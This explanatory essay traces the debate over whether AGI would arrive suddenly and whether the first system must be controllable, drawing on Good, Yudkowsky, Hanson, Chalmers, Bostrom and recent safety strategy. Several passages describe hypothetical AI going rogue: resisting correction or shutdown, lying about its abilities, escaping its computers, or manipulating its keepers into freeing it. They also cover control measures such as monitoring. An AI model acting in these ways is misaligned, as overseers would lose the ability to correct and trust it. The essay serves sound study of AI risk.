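# Would AGI arrive suddenly, and must the first system be controllable?

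## The two claims and how they depend on each other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Two claims have shaped researchers' disagreement about how such a system would first appear and what its developers would have to get right beforehand. The suddenness claim is that AGI would arrive as a jump from much weaker systems. The control claim is that the first AGI must be controllable, because its developers may get no chance to correct a failure and because rivals will soon build their own. The mathematician I. J. Good made early versions of both claims in a 1965 paper.

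A person can accept either claim and reject the other, but the two are connected. If AGI arrived suddenly, its developers would have no slightly weaker system to practise on, so controlling the first AGI would be both harder and more necessary. Gradual arrival would make control easier, but it would not disprove the claim that the first system must be controllable, since the last step could still differ from the earlier ones in an important way.

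Definitions of AGI vary in how high they set the bar. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* sets the bar at AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional, whether as one system or as many working together. The definition used affects the claim that AGI would arrive suddenly. A high bar leaves more room for systems that fall just short of it and still change the world, and if a collection of systems counts, AGI can arrive piece by piece. Superintelligence is a further stage, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

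### Arrival, takeoff and timing

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. "Fast takeoff" should mean that this period is short, but many writers also use the phrase for a sudden jump to AGI. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, called the jump to AGI "sudden emergence" and the rapid takeoff after it "explosive aftermath". A wiki entry on *Sudden emergence* describes it as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI" and notes that "hard takeoff" has the same double meaning.

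Sudden arrival means that AGI follows much weaker systems, with little warning from intermediate ones. Under gradual arrival, slightly weaker systems come first and already have large effects. Gradual arrival can still be fast, because these systems might precede AGI by only a few months.

The usual explanation for rapid growth after AGI is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research that improves AI. In a software intelligence explosion, the gains come from better algorithms, data and code, with no growth in computing hardware. How far this feedback loop would run depends heavily on the returns to research effort (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

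A sudden jump to AGI does not guarantee an intelligence explosion afterwards. If further improvements were hard to find, the new system might improve no faster than its predecessors. AGI could also arrive after years of increasingly useful forerunners and then far surpass human ability within months.

Shah and colleagues treat how soon AGI comes as a separate question from how suddenly it comes, and they state separate assumptions about each. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want safety measures that a company could put in place at short notice. They also find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, so they expect AI to take over part of the safety work. Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow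 fairly gradually. This assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can go in calendar time, but it does let them test their methods step by step. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem.

The older label for gradual arrival, "slow takeoff", is misleading because gradual progress can also be fast. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised the label and tied it to a test based on the growth of the world economy. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that when progress is smooth, each year's AI helps to build the next year's, so the whole process may well finish sooner than if AI contributed nothing to its own development until the end. A commenter on the post gave an example in which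 progress is smooth and takeoff is short but late. Suppose the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations of training and superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Both may be far off, but the second figure is only about three times the first. The computing power of the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the two would arrive within a year of each other.

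*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, explains how AI progress could be fast without being discontinuous. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. The essay estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over four months, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second, while producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 10¹². The chips that trained the model could therefore produce about three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens a second each. The gap between training and running widens as models grow, so the same calculation for a model two generations later gives tens of millions of tasks. If such a model did AI research as well as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would in effect grow from hundreds to tens of millions. The author's best guess is that AI would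 then need less than a year to go from expert level at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity, with no break in the trend. The calculation estimates only the number of workers, however, and the author admits that it is hard to know how much they would speed up research.

### Measuring a jump

Whether progress counts as a jump depends on what one expected beforehand. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as a jump in a technology's performance and measures it by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates this as the time the old trend would have needed to produce the gain since the last record, minus the time that actually passed. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of more than 100 years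 is large. The group calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

In an invented example, the best AI system scores 100 on some test, and the record has been rising by 5 points a year. Two years later, a new system scores 170. At the old rate, that 70-point gain would have taken 14 years instead of 2, so the discontinuity is 12 years, a moderate one. If the record had instead been rising by 5 percent a year, the gain would have taken just under 11 years. The discontinuity would then be about 9 years and would no longer meet the threshold. Real cases can be far more sensitive to the assumed trend. AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate itself keeps rising.

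Measuring jumps in years of progress also gives inconsistent results once research accelerates. If AI took over most AI research and fit 20 years of progress, at the old pace, into one year, annual measurements would show a 19-year discontinuity, while monthly measurements would show no single step close to ten years. Measured against research effort, as Shah and colleagues prefer, the same year may contain no jump. But a smooth curve does little to help developers learn from each system before building the next if each step lasts only three weeks.

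### What "controllable" covers

A system is controllable if its developers can direct, correct and stop it. Either the system's goals or outside safeguards could make this possible. An aligned system has the goals its developers intended. Outside safeguards include monitoring what the system does and limiting what it can access.

Shah and colleagues use two lines of defence against misalignment. They first try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. In case that fails, they follow computer security practice and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. Many researchers use the term "AI control" only for this second line of defence. "Controllable" is broader and includes a misaligned system for as long as its safeguards hold.

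In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says that an AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting correction or shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. If enough of this happens and nobody corrects it, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, which Carlsmith calls a loss of control. An AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue in this sense, though it would if it refused to give back command of the army. A controllable AGI may therefore still be a disaster for everyone except the people who control it.

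### What the control claim needs

The control claim needs the premise that people could not undo a failure, because if they could, the first attempt would not have to succeed. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the premise this way: "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". That occasion is commonly called the first critical try, the first time humans depend on the alignment of a system that could defeat them if it were misaligned. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places it at the point where AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A hostile system fails before that point because it lacks the means to succeed, but afterward the outcome depends on what the system chooses to do.

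The first critical try might not be the first AGI. A system that only matches skilled humans might be unable to overpower a world that was watching it. The danger would then come later in takeoff, or from many AI systems acting together. The usual control claim assumes that the first AGI will be strong enough to overpower the world, either when it arrives or very soon after. A short takeoff makes this assumption more plausible, even if AGI itself arrives gradually.

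The control claim needs more than irreversibility, because people sometimes get hard things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which people practised for where the stakes were lower and the conditions similar. The claim therefore also needs the premise that people can't learn enough from weaker systems. Yudkowsky (2026) defends this premise in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with the example of NASA's Mars Observer. The probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky argues that every survivable AI experiment has to use a system that could not kill everyone, which makes it unlike the system that matters, just as lending someone ten dollars does not show whether to trust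 that person with a billion. Yudkowsky also doubts that gradual progress would help much, and compares it to the German advance through the Ardennes in 1940, when units arrived one after another but France still had no time to rebuild its defences in between. Several commenters replied that the real dispute is over how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and that analogies cannot settle it. That seems right, and it is why evidence about actual AI systems matters so much here.

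The remaining premise is that the developer has rivals. A developer that alone could build AGI might wait as long as it liked. In practice, a developer is ahead of the next one by a limited time, called its lead, and taking time for safety uses up that lead. Carlsmith notes that even a developer with safe superintelligence may be unable to prevent a loss of control, because less careful developers hold more power or because its own safety methods are too slow to compete. One proposed remedy is a pivotal act, which is a single action with an early AGI that prevents anyone from building an uncontrolled one. Another is pacing, which means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve so that safety work can keep up.

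### Four cases for the first developer

What the first developer should do depends on how AGI arrives and how long the developer's lead is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates for different scenarios. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, a US government effort might secure one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. Under Plan D, where the company has little will to act, there is almost no lead, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power. In the table, a long lead means years and a short one means months or less.

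| | Long lead | Short lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden arrival** | Safeguards must hold from the first day on an unfamiliar system. If they do, the developer has years to study it before relying on it. | Safeguards must hold from the first day, and rivals arrive before the developer has learned much. Nearly all safety work has to come before AGI. |
| **Gradual arrival** | The developer can practise on weaker systems and then spend its lead on testing and repair. | The developer can practise on weaker systems, but so can its rivals, and safety depends on all of them. |

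If AGI arrives suddenly and its developer has a long lead, the outcome depends most heavily on that one organisation. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for a single deployment to matter more than all others. The developer would face no pressure from rivals, and its own failures would be the main danger. The jump might surprise the developer as well as the outside world, and a system that nobody recognised as dangerous would run under ordinary precautions.

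The control claim is strongest if the lead is also short. If a developer three months ahead stops for a year, another developer overtakes it, so the world does not gain a year. For developers to stop together, they would have to have agreed to it before any near-AGI system gave them evidence that stopping was necessary.

A leading developer has the most room to correct mistakes if AGI arrives gradually and its lead over competitors is long. It can find and fix faults in systems too weak to do lasting harm, then take its time over the last steps. This combination may be hard to get, because useful early systems attract money and competitors and show everyone which methods work. The conditions that make arrival gradual therefore tend to shorten the lead.

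The remaining case is gradual arrival among close rivals. There would be time to test AI slightly below human level and to involve governments, as the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, but competition among many parties would decide the outcome and no one could steer it. The first developer would then have to do more than control its own system. A comment on *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* lists what would have to be in place by the first critical try: working alignment methods, careful decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers, perhaps helped by earlier failures that were alarming but survivable.

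A short lead gives a larger advantage in capability if takeoff is fast. If AI research ran ten times faster after AGI, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader could then be far ahead in capability but still have only three months to find out whether its system was safe.

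## The intelligence explosion argument, 1965 to 2013

I. J. Good helped Alan Turing break German codes during the Second World War and later became a professor of statistics in Virginia. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He said this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

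### Good's premises and his condition

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, which makes it a superintelligence in today's terms. His argument has four premises:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than people are.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
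4. The new machine could do the same, and so could each one after it.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument has a gap, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* by arguing that if people designed the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. Good also assumed that each machine could in turn design a better one, an assumption that Toby Ord makes explicit in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

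Good had an economic reason to expect that progress would not pause at human level. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. If so, the first machine worth building would already be superintelligent.

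Good had drawn a similar conclusion from human evolution in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an early use of evolution as evidence about AI. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors had human form for only about the last million. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but going from there to a "baby Newton" would add only a small percentage to the cost. He also mentioned a possible obstacle, that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was less specific and thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

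In his most famous sentence, Good says that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the sentence almost always leave out the condition, and Chalmers is one of them.

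Good's condition is an early and demanding form of the control claim. He expected the machine to teach people how to control it, which would help only if it was already cooperative and truthful before anyone could check. An uncooperative and untruthful machine could give false instructions, and its owners would have no better expert to ask.

Good came to see competition between countries to build these machines as more dangerous. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would confer, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. In the 1966 novel *Colossus*, which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline, the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes control of the planet. Good had opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival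 depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He expected the event to surprise perhaps even the researchers who caused it, who might only have been adjusting the settings of a model that had never done anything remarkable. He argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages. He also argued that locking the machine up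 would not work for long, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that looked helpful and also set it free.

### The nuclear pile

Good's argument does not explain why progress would be slow before the explosion and fast during it. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

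The reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The behaviour of the pile depended on *k*, the average number of further splittings that each splitting caused. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 on the night of December 1, with cadmium rods in place to absorb neutrons. The next day Fermi had the last rod drawn out in small steps. Each time the radiation rose and levelled off, until in mid-afternoon it kept climbing. With *k* at about 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, enough for 14 doublings, which multiplied the radiation by about 16,000.

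In Yudkowsky's example, each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, and the chain stops after about 1,700. If the figure is 1.0006 instead, the number of improvements in each round doubles every 1,155 rounds, and the arithmetic sets no limit on the growth. Human researchers could move an AI from the lower figure to the higher one by slow, steady work, just as the physicists had added layers to the pile at a steady rate. Building the pile took years, but once it was critical, events in it happened at the speed of nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky concludes that the pace of AI research is likewise a poor guide to how fast a self-improving AI would move.

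The analogy shows that smooth inputs can have an abrupt result, but not whether AI research has such a threshold. The comparison is also imperfect. In the pile, the arrangement of uranium and graphite set *k*, and extra neutrons did not raise it. In a self-improving AI, the intelligence that grows also determines how fast it grows. Each improvement could make the next one easier, or it could use up the easy improvements and push the AI's equivalent of *k* back below 1.

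The story also bears on control. Fermi could stop the reaction by hand because a little under 1 percent of the neutrons from uranium come out seconds late. As long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than that fraction, growth has to wait for the late neutrons. Past that point, the radiation can double many times a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, concludes that if some unknown effect had raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone. Fermi's experiment was safe because he understood the process well enough to stay within a narrow margin, and nobody had a comparable theory of self-improving AI.

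### How many people have to get it right

Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters or AI developers, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. He considered local strategies the most practical in general, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics.

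Which strategy could work for AI depends on facts about AI that people cannot choose. A majoritarian strategy is enough if the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone and a majority of friendly AIs (Yudkowsky's term for AIs whose goals are good for people) can protect humanity from a few hostile ones. Researchers can then copy whatever works, and legislators can penalise those whose systems cause harm. But if a single hostile AI can destroy humanity and no friendly AI can stop people from building more AIs, everyone would have to succeed every time. Yudkowsky thought this hopeless, because with enough attempts someone would eventually fail.

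Yudkowsky thought a third possibility more likely and called it the first-mover effect. The outcome would depend mainly on whichever mind first crossed some key threshold, such as the point where self-improvement sustains itself. This requires that the first AI past the threshold be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and to prevent later hostile AIs from doing so if it is friendly. Yudkowsky's precedent was humans, who became dominant because they developed speech, technology and abstract thought slightly before their relatives did. Under these assumptions, one team has to succeed only once, but at the first attempt and before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. This is the full claim that the first system must be controllable, and here it depends directly on a sudden gain in power.

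Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were likely but not certain, and argued that people should prepare for them even so. An AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump should also stay friendly if progress is slow, whereas a plan that relies on slow progress could fail completely if there was a jump. If no jump came, people should still be able to switch to a majoritarian strategy. However, this argument leaves out some disadvantages of preparing for a jump. A team that expects one has less reason to learn from weaker systems, and a team that plans to act alone may do little to build the cooperation that a gradual arrival would require.

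### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these ideas with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's abilities. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. According to Hanson, they disagreed most about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent.

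Hanson and Yudkowsky also had different technologies in mind. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the book, explains that Hanson expected people to learn to emulate human brains in software, and that he thought cheap copies of human minds would then transform the labour market and the economy. Yudkowsky gave more weight to an AI that builds a smarter AI and becomes able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

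Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund tools that will help it build better tools, until it outgrows the rest of the economy. Investors would be right to hesitate, because every company uses tools to improve its tools and buys most of them from others. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart's team used its own inventions to work on the next ones, but never came close to dominating the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had helped with only a small part of the team's thinking. The brains that did the rest stayed the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the thing that made the improvements.

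Hanson also made a broader argument from trade. No firm, city or country makes most of what it uses, and those that try are poor. An AI project that kept its discoveries secret would have to do without everyone else's, and one that traded would soon find others using its ideas. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects of the time gave up little by working alone, because each program stored what it had learned in its own form and other programs could not simply take over that knowledge.

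Yudkowsky also argued that a moderate pace was unlikely once an AI was improving itself. Either each improvement would help too little to produce the next and the process would stop, or the gains would build on one another and the AI would "foom", rapidly becoming far more capable. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

A simple model helps to test this. Let intelligence *I* grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself, so that d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*a*</sup>. If *a* is exactly 1, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *a* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *I* becomes infinite at a finite date. If *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. So, as Yudkowsky said, only one exact value gives steady doubling in the long run. But a real AI's intelligence has to rise by only a finite amount, and over a finite range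 the exact value of *a* matters much less. Let the unit of time be how long the AI would need to double its starting intelligence if it kept adding intelligence at its initial rate. A thousandfold rise then takes about 5 units if *a* is 1.1, 7 if it is 1, and 10 if it is 0.9. The time becomes much longer only when *a* is well below 1, reaching 61 units at 0.5. A broad range of values therefore gives growth that is fast without being explosive.

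### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence for a jump was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. In the 2006 chapter, he noted that the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large. The two species are close relatives, and selection worked on human ancestors more or less steadily for millions of years. Yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. He added in the debate that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the previous comparable step. If returns to improving brains had been falling steeply, each step should have taken much longer than the one before.

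Hanson thought that culture explained most of the human advantage. Once our ancestors could reliably copy one another's discoveries, knowledge accumulated across generations, and even a small improvement in the ability to share it could eventually put one species far ahead of another. On this account, AI would not bring a similar jump, because it would enter a world that already shares its knowledge. Hanson also argued that those who began each great change kept a smaller share of the gains than those who began the previous one. Humans displaced their closest relatives, but foragers could take up farming, and when Britain industrialised, other countries bought its machines and copied them.

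The evidence from evolution is hard to use for either side. It is a single case, and it doesn't show how much of what people achieved over thousands of years came from better brains rather than accumulated knowledge. Christiano later objected that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers aim at useful abilities all along.

Yudkowsky also described how steady progress in AI could look like a sudden jump. On a scale of intelligence that starts with an amoeba, a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, though people think of them as opposite ends. An AI could rise steadily past the level of a mouse and a chimpanzee and still look stupid, then cross the whole human range in about a month. Yudkowsky did not expect exactly this, mainly because he thought self-improvement would not be steady. But his argument shows that a small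 step could look surprisingly large, even without a feedback loop.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson preferred to forecast from the long record of economic growth, in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate for a very long time until a new way of life made growth much faster. The figures below are approximate, and those for the earliest period measure population.

| Way of life | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous one |
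|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 to 300 times |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

Another change of this size would cut the doubling time of the world economy from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson's estimate was slightly faster, a week to a month, and he expected the transition to take a few years at most. He therefore expected fast change, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project would get far ahead of everyone else or the whole economy would speed up together.

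Hanson estimated that an AI would need about sixty doublings in capability to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. Even if the economy doubled every week, sixty doublings would take more than a year. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be proposing that a single AI might complete sixty doublings in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. He argued that no growth economist would predict such a rate and that no historical trend supported it.

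Yudkowsky answered that the human brain had barely changed between the start of farming and the start of industry. The growth record therefore shows what a fixed kind of brain does with increasing knowledge, and it gives little evidence about what happens when the brain itself improves. This is a serious objection to extrapolating the trend. But Yudkowsky's preferred comparisons, the origin of life and the origin of human minds, were even fewer than Hanson's, and Hanson saw no reason to treat them as the right ones. Both sets have too few cases to establish a probability.

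### Many pieces of content or a few insights

The dispute about one project or many also depended on what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought a capable mind needs an enormous number of separate pieces of content, such as facts, skills and useful methods, and that these matter more than any single insight into how minds work. If so, a project with a clever new design would still have to collect all that content, much of which would belong to other people. Hanson compared minds to cities, which work well because countless details fit together. Nobody expects an architect to discover a theory of cities and build one that draws in the whole world's population.

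Hanson's example from AI was the work of Douglas Lenat. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that discovered useful rules of thumb and could also revise the rules it used for making discoveries. It designed fleets that won a national tournament of a naval war game two years in a row. Eurisko was one of the few real systems that improved its own methods, but its improvement gradually stopped. Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and Hanson thought he was right. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn by itself.

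Yudkowsky thought Cyc had put its effort in the wrong place. A human baby is born with almost none of the facts in Cyc and learns them because its brain has the right structure. The instructions for building that brain have to fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data, and only a small part of that differs from a chimpanzee's. Researchers who found the right structure could therefore leave the AI to acquire the content by itself. The two positions are partly compatible, because a general learning method can be short and still need a vast amount of material to learn from. The practical question is how long the learning takes and whether rivals can obtain the same material.

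### Chalmers's formal version

Chalmers set out the argument in steps that other philosophers could examine. He uses "AI" to mean a machine of at least human-level intelligence. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that human by at least as much as the human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each claim holds only if there are no defeaters, such as a disaster, a general lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the next step.

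The step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method of creating AI, meaning one that people can improve to create smarter systems. Brain emulation might not be extendible, since it could reproduce a human mind without showing anyone how to improve it. Ordinary programming or machine learning would be more likely to be extendible.

Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis for the step from AI+ to AI++. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 25th successor is more than ten times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Good's premises are consistent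 with both outcomes, so his conclusion depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

Chalmers recognised another gap in the argument. Skill at designing AI might reinforce itself, but a system's other abilities would improve with it only if they were closely enough connected to it. A machine could become extraordinarily good at designing chips or algorithms without becoming equally good at politics or biology. This also matters for control, because a system would have to be good at more than AI research to overpower the people around it.

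Chalmers also treated speed separately from intelligence. If designers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end it sooner, but the calculation shows how a steady trend turns into an explosion once the researchers speed up too.

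On control, Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world and studying it from outside. Complete safety would require letting no information in or out, but then nobody could observe the AI. Once people do observe it, a sufficiently intelligent system might influence them. Two years later, Chalmers (2012) restated the central claim in *The singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. The claim was that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless specific defeating conditions held, which is far weaker than predicting a takeover within weeks. A person could accept it and still expect both a gradual arrival and decades to correct mistakes.

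### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The debate had shown that the answer depended on a rate of return, but nobody had worked out that rate. Yudkowsky (2013) addressed it in a 93-page report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He took up a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg that several people had written formulas for sharp accelerations in economic growth, but hardly anyone had tried to model Good's argument. Yudkowsky argued that what matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its mental work to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is the amount of additional mental work these let it do.

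The report cites several kinds of evidence of this return, each open to more than one reading. Chess programs, for example, had gained a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. Whether this return diminishes depends on whether one counts points or odds of winning, and neither measures intelligence in general. In points, the return looks strongly diminishing, since each further gain takes twice as much computing power. But points measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 60 points multiplies those odds by about 1.4 anywhere on the scale.

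The performance of computer chips had doubled regularly for decades, but manufacturers had to spend more and more on research to keep the pace. Critics of the intelligence explosion argument could take this as a sign that each improvement was harder than the last. Yudkowsky replied that the engineers' brains had stayed the same throughout, so the record does not show what would happen if the engineers ran on the chips they designed.

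The report also treats human evolution more carefully than the earlier comparison with chimpanzees did. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges the brain only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. Yudkowsky takes the long growth of human ancestors' brains as evidence that this benefit was rising, presumably because improved wiring made better use of the extra tissue. This would mean that algorithms and hardware helped each other, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent a brain becomes when it triples in size. There are also other possible explanations for the growth. Cooking would have made it easier to supply a larger brain with energy, and rivalry within a group would have rewarded cleverness even if cleverness was no easier to produce.

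Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which ones the historical record had ruled out. In 2013 nobody had numbers precise enough to do this for AI research. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort on software, became central to the argument only in the 2020s. The share of AI research that depends on things other than thinking, such as running experiments and manufacturing chips, was also unknown. If a tenth of the time needed for an advance goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast researchers would make progress only ten times faster. Hanson's forecast of shared growth assumed that discoveries spread quickly, but nobody had measured how long a leading AI project could keep its methods from its rivals, or how that compared with the time a self-improving system would need to get too far ahead for them to catch up.

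## First-mover advantage and the race to be first, 2013 to 2018

Yudkowsky's first-mover effect assumed that one project could get far enough ahead to decide what happened to everyone else. The lead it would need depends on the speed of takeoff. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, explained why in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He argued that if the leading project gets through takeoff in less time than its lead over the next project, no other project will have anything comparable when the leader becomes overwhelmingly strong.

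### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom wrote the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. The effort comes from the project's staff, from the rest of the world and, increasingly, from the system itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where the system starts to contribute most of the effort.

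Suppose that recalcitrance stays constant, outside researchers always contribute one unit of effort, and the system contributes as many units as it has intelligence. If its intelligence starts at 0 and takes eight months to reach 1, the crossover, it reaches 3, 7 and 15 over the next three eight-month periods. Growth speeds up even though the work never gets easier, but it doesn't jump at the crossover.

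Rising recalcitrance can cancel this effect. When the system does nearly all the work, its intelligence rises by the same amount each year if recalcitrance grows in proportion to that intelligence. If recalcitrance grows more slowly, growth in intelligence still accelerates.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low, at least for a while. If software was the last missing piece, there might already be enough computers to run the new system very fast or in many copies. A system that had just learned to read well could also quickly absorb a large library of human knowledge. He expected optimisation power to rise as well, because early success would attract money and staff, and the system would then take over the work of improving itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, he thought a fast or medium takeoff was likely but could not exclude a slow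 one.

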